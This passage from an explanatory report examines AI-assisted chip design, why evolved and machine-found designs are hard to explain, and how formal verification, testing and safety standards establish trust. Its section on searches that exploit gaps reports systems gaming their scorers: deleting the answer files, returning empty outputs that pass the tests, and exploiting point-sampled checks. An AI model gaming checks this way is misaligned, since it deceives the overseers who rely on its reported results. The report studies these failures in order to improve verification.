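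VerTQ is stronger evidence of design ability than VerCore, but its testing was less thorough. Verkor had few simulation servers, so its full test used only 64 tokens of text, while real users often send thousands. During testing, the system found that one unit in its design calculated exponentials with a formula that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and it replaced the formula with a more precise one.

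The second paper also gives the system a little too much credit in places. It reports that Design Conductor chose very different structures for an encryption circuit on an FPGA and on ASAP7. But the system's instructions, reprinted a page later, included advice that the FPGA structure would be too slow on ASAP7 and that certain tables should be split into many short steps. Carrying out that advice was still substantial work. The finished circuit encrypts 128 bits per tick at 3.2 GHz, or about 410 gigabits per second, which the paper compares favorably with commercial designs.

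### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a real and much larger chip that OpenAI designed for inference (running trained AI models to answer users' requests). OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with the chip company Broadcom and reported that it had gone from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design is sent to the factory, in nine months. OpenAI believes that this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip made for a specific purpose.

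Krishna and colleagues write that bringing a leading-edge chip to market usually takes 18 to 36 months, but that covers more than the period from initial design to tape-out. OpenAI also doesn't report how much planning came before the nine months.

In June, OpenAI credited its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". It also credited close work between its hardware and software engineers, as well as Broadcom's experience in silicon implementation, which turns a design into something a factory can make. Broadcom supplied the networking technology, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards, racks and systems. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so it's impossible to tell from the nine months how much time the models saved.

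OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) adds that AI helped engineers explore different implementations and optimize the arithmetic circuits, which let them fit more computing power on the chip. PrefixRL and AlphaEvolve also improved arithmetic circuits. Software can check an adder or multiplier against an exact specification, and an AI chip contains thousands of copies, so even a small improvement can justify a long search.

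The August results come from tests that OpenAI ran itself, using a public benchmark called InferenceX. They compare how many tokens per second the chips process for each kilowatt of rated power. Jalapeño's rating is 700 watts. OpenAI compared it with Nvidia's GB200, rated at 1,200 watts per chip, on the first model below and with the GB300, rated at 1,400, on the other two. Multiplying each result by the chip's rating gives the speed per chip:

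| AI model | Per kilowatt: Jalapeño | Per kilowatt: Nvidia | Per chip: Jalapeño | Per chip: Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 59,800 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 13,700 | 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 12,700 | 16,600 |

Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt at peak as Nvidia's chip, but a single Nvidia chip did more work on two of the three models. Power is a sensible basis for comparison because electricity limits many data centres. These figures use rated power, however, and Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts in sustained use in these tests, so they may understate its advantage unless Nvidia's chips also ran well below their ratings. Jalapeño responded faster, finishing a request to DeepSeek R1 in 1.65 seconds compared with 5.99 for Nvidia's chip.

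These are good results for a company's first chip, but they measure the whole design, including people's decisions about its structure. Much of the gain could come from OpenAI's choice to build the chip for one kind of work. In August the company planned to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026.

### Agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, now offer agents. Most work on verification, which is often estimated at over half the cost of a chip, according to Krishna and colleagues. The agents write tests, run them, trace failures and suggest fixes. They also try to raise coverage, the share of the chip's possible situations that the tests exercise.

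Vendors report large productivity gains that are hard to check. Cadence advertises up to 10 times higher productivity with its ChipStack agent, launched in early 2026. In July, Synopsys (2026) reported that a new agent produced validated Verilog up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage. According to a footnote, the comparison is with traditional workflows that don't use the company's agent technology, but the footnote doesn't name a chip or team or give a number of hours.

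Customers have reported smaller or narrower gains. Tenstorrent, a processor company, evaluated ChipStack on three blocks for three months and found that it cut verification time by up to a factor of four. Altera, which makes FPGAs, reported a tenfold reduction in effort in some areas. Qualcomm called its early results encouraging but gave no figure. All three statements come from Cadence's press release, which would be unlikely to include unfavorable results.

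Synopsys (2026) also announced an agent that finds the causes of failed tests, and the chip company AMD was evaluating it. In early trials, the agent shortened debugging by 25% to 40%. A 40% cut makes debugging about 1.7 times as fast, which is useful but far less than the 50-fold speedup reported for a different task.

Siemens has made narrower claims. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, says Siemens's agents continually check their decisions with physics-based software. Burke works for Futurum, which has advised many technology companies, but he points out which numbers come from the vendors and lists "audited baselines" for the 50-fold claim among the things still to watch for.

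| Vendor | Vendor's claim | What customers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Up to 10 times higher productivity in writing and checking designs | Altera: about 10 times less verification effort in some areas. Tenstorrent: up to 4 times less verification time on three blocks |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster to validated Verilog | AMD: evaluating the debugging agent, no figure of its own |
| Siemens | Over 10 times faster measurement of standard cells | STMicroelectronics: weeks of debugging saved with a related layout tool |

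The difference between a 4-fold and a 50-fold speedup is smaller for a whole project than for a single task. If verification is half of the work, making it 4 times faster cuts the total by about 38%, and making it 50 times faster cuts it by 49%. The other half soon limits further gains, so vendors are also developing agents for layout, analog circuits and circuit boards.

Many of these products are still in trials. In July, Synopsys's customers were evaluating its agents, which the company planned to release in the second half of the year. *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence planned to give select customers early access in the last quarter of 2026 to language models trained specifically for chip design.

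### What the agents depend on

The agents write Verilog and tests and decide which program to run next. They generally leave synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis to the software engineers already used. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) observes that the new agents "all answer to older tools". Cadence's agents call the company's existing programs, while Verkor used OpenROAD for VerCore and the FPGA maker's software for VerTQ.

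The older tools also catch the language models' errors. The timing report shows whether a design is fast enough, whatever the model predicted. Spike, which people wrote, similarly checks the results of a processor's instructions. An agent working on a new kind of chip may have no such reference. For VerTQ, Design Conductor had to compare its results with a software version of the algorithm, and it used many tokens working out whether small differences in rounding were harmless or signs of a bug.

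In All About Industries' *When AI No Longer Just Assists but Controls EDA Workflows*, Amit Gupta of Siemens says that general-purpose agents don't automatically know how to configure chip-design tools, because public training data contains little of the practical knowledge required. Hsu's experience suggests that this is less of a problem with simple cores and open-source tools, but commercial chips involve far more data and many more settings. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI, which has its own general-purpose models, is working with the toolmaker Synopsys on a specialized model that will operate the existing tools.

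People still choose the product and its goals. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project from October in which a person set goals for each stage, proposed techniques such as starting several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design and testing. In one arrangement, a stronger language model assigned and reviewed tasks, and a cheaper one carried them out. Agents using the cheaper model ran 115 simulations and produced 40 FPGA layouts, four of which they tested on a real board.

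Krishna and colleagues found that human review of the output had become the main bottleneck for Design Conductor 2.0. The only remedy they had found was for engineers to think through the limits on speed, power and area before the agents start.

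## What exactly is it that engineers cannot explain?

Jeff Dean called one of AlphaEvolve's circuits counterintuitive. Kaushik Sengupta says people cannot really understand his group's radio structures, and in 1997 Adrian Thompson had no idea how his tone circuit worked. These remarks describe different problems, and saying that nobody understands a design can mean at least four things.

A design may be too large for one person to follow, although every part of it is ordinary. For example, nobody could have followed all of Intel's 80486 processor, but any of its designers could have traced what a particular gate did.

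Engineers may know all the physics of a design but be unable to explain why its individual parts are there. In Princeton's pixelated radio amplifier, an engineer can calculate the current in any pixel but can't say what that pixel is for.

A device may rely on a physical effect that nobody has identified. Thompson's tone circuit measures the length of a pulse using some property of the silicon that its analysts never found.

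A design may also have a good explanation that nobody has looked for yet. The lowpass filter that Koza's program produced came with no explanation, but an engineer who drew the circuit would recognize Campbell's patented ladder.

Better records and more people can deal with a design's size, and laboratory measurements might identify an unknown physical effect. Strange designs that use known physics are harder to judge, because nobody can tell in advance whether there is a reason for their strangeness.

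### Why people can explain their own designs

*The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) argues that people can understand many complex systems because the systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts affect one another only weakly compared with what goes on inside each part. Simon's example is a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Some hours after the heating goes off, all the cubicles in a room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Someone studying how heat moves between rooms therefore needs only one temperature for each room.

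A clocked chip works in much the same way, since a module's neighbours see only the values in its registers at each tick.

This separation lets engineers explain a device functionally, by describing the job of each part, such as the power supply or the loudspeaker in a radio. An engineer who knows these jobs can predict what will go wrong if a part breaks and replace it with anything that does the same job. If every part strongly affected every other, nobody could describe one part's job without describing the whole device.

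*Chapter 8*, a set of university notes on a later version of Simon's essay, describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar would need about 5 × 10^19 tries on average to open it. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. The notes also report Simon's doubt about whether people understand the world because it is made of parts that can be worked out separately, or see only such parts because they miss everything else.

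Doubt about whether a system divides into parts with separate jobs matters less for engineered things, because engineers separate the parts on purpose and give up some performance to do it. An evolutionary algorithm is not designed to produce this separation. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, their paper on the tone circuit, Thompson and Layzell warn that an evolved system may not divide this way. They suggest asking narrower questions instead, such as whether a circuit will stay reliable. They found their methods closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering in some respects.

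Evolved circuits don't always have separable parts, but the one these engineers studied partly did. They could explain what each of its three parts does, but not how the first one senses the length of the pulse.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, thought Simon was a little optimistic about the links between a system's parts. Their effects are nonlinear, so a weak link can matter a great deal. In the tone circuit, a difference too small for Thompson and Layzell to detect during the pulse determines the final output. Cilliers proposes treating complex systems as "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time", which describes this circuit well.

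### Lessons from evolved adders and multipliers

In the late 1990s, Julian Miller's group at Napier University in Edinburgh asked whether people could learn general design rules by studying evolved circuits of increasing size. *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, by Miller, Kalganova and colleagues, starts with adders. One evolved one-bit adder needed three gates, two XORs and a multiplexer, instead of the usual five. If the two bits differ, the multiplexer passes on the incoming carry, and if they match, it passes on one of the bits. The saving depends on how you count gates, since a multiplexer can itself take three simpler ones.

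The best evolved two-bit adder had six gates, arranged as two copies of the three-gate circuit, with the carry from one feeding the other. Anyone who sees both circuits can extend the pattern to adders of any size. Engineers had known this rule, called ripple-carry, for decades, but the algorithm was given no information about it.

Multipliers gave stranger results. To multiply two numbers between 0 and 3, a conventional circuit does long multiplication in binary, adding up columns and carrying to the left. One evolved circuit also had seven gates, but it computed the 4s digit of the answer without using a carry. It sets that digit to 1 when both numbers are at least 2, unless both are odd. This works because 2 × 2 = 4 (100 in binary) and 2 × 3 = 6 (110) have a 1 in the 4s place, while 3 × 3 = 9 (1001) does not. Miller and colleagues remark that the algebra linking the evolved circuits to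 the conventional one is "not obvious at all", but this step can be explained in one sentence, even though an engineer following long multiplication would not arrive at it.

They then looked for such tricks by counting how often each small combination of gates appeared in their correct two-bit multipliers. The combination that produces the 4s digit was among the most common, although the conventional circuit doesn't contain it.

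The trick did not lead to a general rule. For three-bit numbers, the group ran the search 550 times, for about three million generations each, and got 178 correct circuits. The best conventional design known to them used 30 two-input gates, and 29 of the evolved circuits used fewer. The smallest had 27, but the researchers found that one gate did nothing, so it needed only 26. They could see no repeating modules in it.

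Miller, Job and Vassilev (2000), in *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits-Part I*, reported three-bit multipliers with 24 gates, 20% fewer than the conventional circuit. Vassilev and Miller, in *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge*, reached 23 by starting from the conventional circuit and letting it drift through changes that kept it correct. The saving was smaller for four-bit multipliers. *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits* (Vassilev, Job and Miller, 2000) gives 57 gates, a saving of 10.9%, which implies that the conventional circuit has 64.

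The rule named in the abstract of the 2000 paper on principles is ripple-carry, which came from the adders, although the paper is sometimes remembered as having drawn new rules from evolved multipliers. Vassilev and Miller wrote that nobody had yet inferred reusable modules with the good features of the evolved designs. So the group could explain individual tricks in a multiplier, but not how to build a larger one from them.

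### Quantum experiments that people explained afterwards

Mario Krenn's programs for designing physics experiments have had more success. In 2014, as a doctoral student, Krenn wrote MELVIN, a program that combined simulated lasers, crystals and beam splitters at random and calculated the result. It kept useful arrangements as building blocks for later attempts.

Krenn wanted complicated kinds of entanglement, in which particles of light (photons) share a single quantum state, so measuring one determines the result of measuring another. Krenn illustrates this with colours in *AI Finds A Way*. In a three-dimensional entangled pair, both photons are red, both are green or both are blue. Two crystals can make two such pairs, which allows 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn expected at most nine dimensions. After a week, the program had found a design with ten dimensions.

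Krenn had assumed that each crystal would make one pair of photons. In MELVIN's design, either crystal could make all four, and the paths overlapped so that it was impossible to tell which crystal had made them. The photons are then in a superposition of both possibilities, so their origin becomes one more property that can be entangled. After a few days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, who supervised the doctorate, Krenn found that Leonard Mandel had used this technique in a simpler experiment in the early 1990s. The group could then extend the idea to many other cases by hand. Its 2017 paper on the subject is unusual because, as Krenn says, none of its authors invented its main idea.

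The program's results also revealed a link to mathematics. Krenn's group counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences lists the same numbers as the number of ways to sort all the lines between 2, 4, 6 or 8 points into sets that each pair off every point. Four points, for example, have six lines between them, which can form three such sets in only one way. The group realized that it could draw an experiment as a graph, in which each point is a photon's path and each line is a source that sends one photon along each of the two paths it connects.

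Its later programs search these graphs directly. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020) introduced one of them, Theseus, which strips a solution down to the few connections that matter. According to Scientific American, Krenn's team needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's designs but could understand Theseus's almost immediately.

A design can be baffling even when its graph is readable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a design from the successor program, PyTheus, for entangling two photons that have never met. It looked nothing like the method Zeilinger and others had proposed in 1993, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and in December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University reported building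 it.

### From one design to a formula

In November 2026, three physicists in Iran published a more complete explanation of some of PyTheus's designs in *From Machine-Discovered Graphs to Analytic NOON State Families* (Mahmoudi, Ahmadi and Nouroozi, 2026). These designs produce NOON states, in which N photons are in a superposition of all being in one path and all being in another. Such states allow very precise measurements. PyTheus had found a separate graph for each number of photons, and the physicists derived formulas that cover any number.

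The case of three photons needs only school algebra. Let a and b stand for a photon in each of the two output paths, and c for a photon in a third path, where a detector has to register exactly one. The sources in PyTheus's design create pairs of photons with these relative strengths:

a² + b² − ab + ac + bc

The term a² is a pair with both photons in path a, and the minus sign means that the wave for that pair has the opposite sign. The experiment uses events with two pairs and exactly one photon in path c. One pair must therefore come from the first three terms and the other from the last two. Leaving out c, which the detector absorbs, the product is

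(a² + b² − ab)(a + b) = a³ + b³

The mixed terms a²b and ab² cancel, leaving three photons in a or three in b. For larger NOON states, Mahmoudi and colleagues factorize the target in a similar way and add more detected photons, so researchers no longer have to search for a graph. The designs use N − 2 detected photons, which the team proves is the minimum for a broad class of such schemes.

Krenn's group has also tried to get the general rule from the computer. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes a language model that writes a short Python program instead of a single design. The program generates designs for experiments of increasing size, so researchers can read the pattern in the code. Krenn says understanding earlier solutions often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". *Meta-Designing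 Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) covers several kinds of quantum state for which nobody knew a general rule. For some of them, the model's programs gave correct designs at all three sizes tested.

*Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025) describes another system, AI-Mandel, which proposes ideas in words based on the scientific literature and then uses a design program to turn them into experiments. The researchers wrote follow-up papers on two of its ideas.

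### Simplifying a gravitational-wave detector

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, tiny stretches of space from events such as colliding black holes, by comparing laser light from two arms four kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) had a program adjust up to several hundred settings on a simulated grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers. In about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the program found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for each task.

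Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs "were really not comprehensible by people". The researchers simplified them by making each component as transparent or as reflective as possible and keeping the change if it barely affected the sensitivity. This removed most of the lasers. For three of the designs, they worked out by hand what the remaining parts did.

According to Quanta Magazine, it took months to understand one design's extra three-kilometre loop of light. Random flickers in laser light push on the mirrors, adding low-frequency noise. The light leaving the detector carries both the flicker and the disturbance it caused, so a long cavity can adjust the light until the two largely cancel. Russian physicists had worked out this principle decades earlier. The program's version also sends a little of the light back into the detector, making the detector 1.4 times as sensitive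 at 30 Hz.

The design that Krenn and colleagues call the most unintuitive of the three is meant to detect the aftermath of colliding neutron stars. To get a version simple enough to analyse, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original. Their explanation therefore covers the simplified detector, and some of the original's advantage may come from details that they removed. The Debrief reports that some of the designs contain ideas that scientists don't yet fully understand.

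The parts in Krenn's work are familiar optical components with well-understood physics, which makes the designs easier to explain. An engineer can recognize a cavity or a beam splitter, but a single pixel in a radio chip has no comparable function to recognize. It is also hard to tell from published successes how many designs nobody managed to explain.

### Using things before explaining them

Engineers have long used things before they could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how heat produces work. In the early 1900s, people picked up radio signals by touching a wire to a crystal, decades before physicists could explain why current flowed mostly one way through the contact.

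These cases show that a missing explanation is not enough reason to reject a device that works. The physics of a pixelated radio chip is far better understood than the physics of Newcomen's engine was in his time. But Newcomen's engineers knew what the boiler, the cylinder and the piston were for, so they could repair an engine or build a bigger one. The designer of a pixelated chip doesn't know what each part does. The crystal detector was more like Thompson's circuit, because users had to hunt for a sensitive spot on each crystal, just as Thompson's population had to adapt to each new piece of silicon.

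Without an explanation, engineers mainly lose the ability to design the next device without another search. How much this matters depends on how hard the search is. Chenna and Hashemi's program can design a new power combiner within hours, so the lack of a rule for combiners matters little. Miller's method is far from being able to evolve a 32-bit multiplier from random gates, so engineers who want one need a rule for building it.

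## How can a design be trusted if nobody can explain it?

An engineer who can't explain a circuit may still be able to prove that it is correct. Verification compares a design's behavior with its specification, which doesn't require knowing why each part is there. Software can cover every possible input for many digital blocks, but for radio chips and other analog circuits, engineers have to rely on simulations and measurements at a limited number of points.

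### Proving that two circuits match

Formal equivalence checking is a mathematical way to decide whether two circuits always give the same output. Suppose an engineer has written an XOR gate as

f = ab′ + a′b

and a search program has produced

g = (a + b)(ab)′

Here f is the usual XOR formula, and g is 1 if at least one input is 1 but not both. The checking software connects both circuits to the same inputs and feeds f and g into another XOR gate, whose output, d, is 1 only when f and g differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. The software then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to search the miter for any a and b that make d equal to 1.

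Graz University of Technology's *Logic and Computability* (2022) explains how to turn a circuit into such conditions. An AND gate with inputs p and q and output x needs three: if x is 1 then p is 1, if x is 1 then q is 1, and if p and q are both 1 then x is 1. The number of conditions grows only in proportion to the number of gates.

If d is 1, one of f and g is 1 and the other is 0. But if f is 1, exactly one input is 1, so a + b is 1 and ab is 0, which makes g 1 too. If g is 1, exactly one input is 1, so one of the two terms in f is 1, which makes f 1 too. No input therefore makes d equal to 1, and the circuits are equivalent. If the search had instead produced g = a + b, the solver would have returned a = 1 and b = 1, for which f is 0 and g is 1.

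The check doesn't require anyone to know how the program arrived at g. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) notes that the check gives a proof or a counterexample, not a statistical estimate. Chip companies already rely on it to verify the gates that synthesis software chooses. University of Cambridge lecture notes describe a further check after placement and routing, in which engineers reconstruct the circuit from the shapes that will go to the factory.

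### Why testing is not enough for an adder

An engineer can check an XOR gate by trying all four possible inputs. A 64-bit adder has 128 input bits, which allow 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, pairs of numbers. A billion computers that each tested a billion pairs per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

A random sample can miss a whole type of error. Suppose a 64-bit adder fails only when a carry starts in the lowest column and passes through all the others. The two lowest bits must both be 1, and the two bits in each of the other 63 columns must differ, so the probability that a random input triggers the failure is 1/4 × (1/2)^63, or about 1 in 3.7 × 10^19. *ARES* (2026), a system in which a language model rewrites circuits to improve them, tests each version on 10,000 random inputs, which would have less than one chance in a thousand trillion of catching this error.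 The researchers therefore also run a formal equivalence check on the rewritten code.

An engineer who knows how carries work would deliberately test the long carry. If nobody understands a design, nobody knows which cases are risky, so a proof is more useful.

Solvers can handle wide adders because they don't have to consider all 128 bits at once. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, called sweeping. The software runs random inputs through both circuits and looks for pairs of internal signals that always match. Starting near the inputs, it uses the solver to try to prove that each pair is equal, and merges the pairs that are proved equal. In a pair of adders, once the solver has proved that the carries into column 10 are the same, it can mostly ignore the columns below.

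Multipliers are much harder to verify. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers can't prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers agree on the middle bit of the answer. Another method, which in effect calculates all input combinations at once, takes four minutes, but the memory it needs doubles with each extra input bit. Chen and colleagues therefore built a program that chooses between the two methods. On one industrial circuit with 48 pairs of signals to prove, the SAT solver ran out of time on 10 pairs and the other method ran out of time on 16 different pairs, so together they could prove all 48.

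An unusual structure probably makes this work harder, because a strange multiplier may share few internal signals with an ordinary one.

### Tests that broken designs pass

Equivalence checking needs a second circuit that is known to be right. A new kind of chip may have no such circuit, so engineers depend on tests.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, had four AI agents write circuits that run small language models. These circuits produce one token at a time and store results they need for later tokens. To show how tests can miss errors, the researchers built a small faulty circuit that saved a result twice if the next module was busy. Its stored values were wrong from step 2, but it didn't choose a wrong token until step 6, so a test of the first five tokens would have missed the fault.

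The agents could run a public set of tests while they worked, but the researchers withheld others. 148 designs passed every public test and failed the final check. The researchers also retested 69 designs that had passed the final check. Under new conditions, 45 of them made at least one error within the 32 steps that the original tests had covered, although 2,123 of the 2,208 individual runs were correct. Of the 85 faulty runs, 9 changed only the text, and the rest involved slow memory, a reset in the middle of use, or a start partway through a text.

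The three reference designs, which people had written or closely reviewed, made no errors in the same tests. This is some evidence that human understanding helps, but it comes from only three designs, and they had probably received more work than the agents' designs.

Engineers can measure how good a set of tests is with mutation testing, in which software introduces small faults into a correct circuit, such as an inverted signal, and counts how many the tests catch. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied this method to a widely used collection of problems for AI models that write Verilog. For 72% of the 46 circuits, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three sets of tests caught none, and two of those missed an inverted main output.

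Bhadra's own tests had problems too. At first all 60 sets seemed to reach 95%, but after corrections to the method only 46 did.

### Searches that exploit gaps

Weak tests are a bigger problem when a program is searching for designs that pass them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes several such cases. One program, GenProg, repaired faulty software by evolving changes to it and counting how many tests each version passed. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as being in order.

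In another experiment, a scoring program rated candidate programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave the whole population perfect marks.

Engineering problems had similar gaps. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had specified a maximum. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number wrapped round to zero and the simulator scored it as a very gentle landing.

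The researchers noticed these failures because the results were absurd or suspiciously good. Any optical engineer can see that a 20-metre lens is wrong. An error in a pixelated radio structure would be harder to spot by eye, because nobody knows what a good one should look like.

More recent systems also exploit loopholes in the programs that score their results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the scoring program could check only separate points. If it checks 100 points, a function that dips below zero between two of them will pass. The researchers had to design their scoring programs carefully to close these loopholes.

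A formal proof doesn't help if the specification has a gap. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training language models to write programs with proofs, calls this problem "specification hacking". If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list satisfies it, and a computer can prove this. A complete specification would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

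Researchers who test chip-design agents now try to block such shortcuts. Timing software checks only the signal paths that have a deadline, so an agent could appear to fix a slow path by leaving it without a deadline. The final evaluation in *CLOSER-Bench* (2026) checks for paths without deadlines, confirms that the agent hasn't changed the circuit's logic, and varies the test conditions. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) recommends separating the feedback an agent uses for repairs from the final score, because an agent that sees every test result may fit its design to those particular tests.

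### Analog and radio circuits

Engineers have no routine proof for an amplifier like the one for the XOR gate. The specification of a digital block gives the correct output, 0 or 1, for every input, but an amplifier's output can take any value and depends on the supply voltage, the temperature and the exact dimensions of the transistors, all of which vary continuously. A solver would also need an exact description of each transistor, and the equations in a circuit simulator are approximations fitted to measurements.

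Engineers simulate each design at its corners, which are combinations of extreme conditions. Five manufacturing outcomes, three voltages and three temperatures make 45 corners, so checking 1,000 candidate designs at all of them would take 45,000 simulations. *AnalogScout* (2026), a system in which a language model chooses transistor sizes, reports that sizing uses most of the simulations in analog design. The system reuses earlier results and sends only the best candidates to the final stages.

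Engineers then measure manufactured chips over a range of temperatures and voltages. Corner checks work well if a circuit performs worst at an extreme, but engineers have less reason to expect this of a circuit they can't explain. Radio simulations have a similar weakness because they calculate a structure's behaviour at separate frequencies and could miss a narrow dip between two of them. Corner checks also cover only the conditions someone has thought of. Some of Layzell's evolved oscillators depended on a soldering iron on the next workbench, which is not on any standard list of conditions.

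### How often chips fail the first time

Ordinary chip design also produces many errors. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), run with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on chips and the rest on FPGA designs. Verification took about half of project time. According to Siemens EDA, only 5% of the chip group reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The rest had to change the design and have it manufactured again.

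Earlier surveys gave much higher figures. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that the rate was about 30% to 33% for years, and SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives 24% for the 2022 survey. These figures aren't directly comparable with the latest ones. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that participants came from industry mailing lists until 2022, and have come from a company that supplies survey samples since 2024.

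The fall since 2024 is better evidence, because the method stayed the same, but 5% of 320 people is only 16. The 2026 survey also included many people from processor and AI-accelerator projects, which may be especially hard to get right. Siemens sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although Harry Foster, its chief scientist for verification, warns against blaming any single cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for a second version, but participants also reported problems with power, timing, security and the software built into the chip.

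The survey doesn't separate designs that people understood from those they didn't. Engineers could presumably explain the main parts of most of these chips, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee a working chip.

### What safety standards require

A company that makes chips for aircraft or cars has to convince others that the chips are safe. The main standards are DO-254, published in 2000 for aircraft electronics, and ISO 26262, first published in 2011 for road vehicles. Both require written safety requirements and records that link each requirement to the design and to the tests or analysis that check it, but neither requires the company to explain every gate.

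DO-254 has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. A device counts as simple only if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions. For anything more complex, the developer must also show that the design process was sound, through reviews, controlled changes and traceable requirements. Levels A and B call for additional analysis, which can include formal methods or a check that the tests exercise every element of the design.

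ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It recommends modular designs without unnecessary complexity, and a tangled evolved circuit would not meet that recommendation. At grade D it also sets a target of fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation. To estimate the rate, engineers work out what would happen if each part failed. They could do this for an unexplained circuit by simulating the faults one at a time, though they would have more cases to consider without modules.

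Both standards also cover design software. If a tool could introduce an error, the developer must either check its output independently or show that the tool is reliable. That seems to allow a search program that nobody can fully predict, as long as its output passes an independent check. An adder with a formal proof could probably meet such requirements. Thompson's tone circuit almost certainly could not, because nobody knows which conditions affect the part that measures time.

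Car chips often contain two copies of a processor, plus a circuit that compares their outputs. The comparison catches a random fault in one copy, whether or not anyone understands the processor, but it can't catch a design error, because both copies have it.

### Can verification replace understanding?

Chip companies already accept that nobody can explain every gate that synthesis software chooses. In Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026), a product marketing manager extends this argument to the company's AI agents. Physics-based software checks the agents' decisions.

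The argument for trusting a verified design without an explanation is strong for arithmetic circuits, where a proof covers every input and timing analysis checks that even slow gates settle within the clock cycle. Google could safely use AlphaEvolve's rewritten circuit after verification, whatever anyone thought of its logic. People still need to understand the specification, but it is usually much shorter than the design.

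A check gives weaker grounds for trust when it is a simulation. Feldt's aircraft controllers also passed a physics-based check. A search that runs thousands of candidates through one simulator may find designs that pass only because of the simulator's errors, so the final check should use a different simulator or a real chip. Measurements of manufactured radio chips are therefore better evidence than the simulations that guided the search, although the measurements also cover only some conditions.

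Understanding a design helps engineers judge how it will behave in conditions they haven't tested. For example, Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation of the tone circuit gave them good reason to expect that it wouldn't suddenly fail after weeks of normal running, which no short test could have shown.

Whole systems are harder to check than single blocks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when its hardware, software and power management interact, even if every block is correct and every formal check passes. An unexplained block adds little to this problem if its specification is complete, but a lot if it affects its neighbours in ways the specification leaves out, as Layzell's oscillators might.

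Understanding also matters when a check fails, because someone has to find the cause. Wang and colleagues compared agents that saw only wrong outputs with agents that also saw the first wrong value stored inside the circuit. With outputs alone, 144 of 384 attempts produced an accepted design, using 13.4 hours of agent time per accepted design. With the internal values, 295 did, using 6.5 hours per accepted design. The designer of a pixelated radio structure can run the search again if a simulation shows a problem. If the fault appears only in the manufactured chip, the designer first has to find what the simulation left out.

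## Does automated design make innovation faster?

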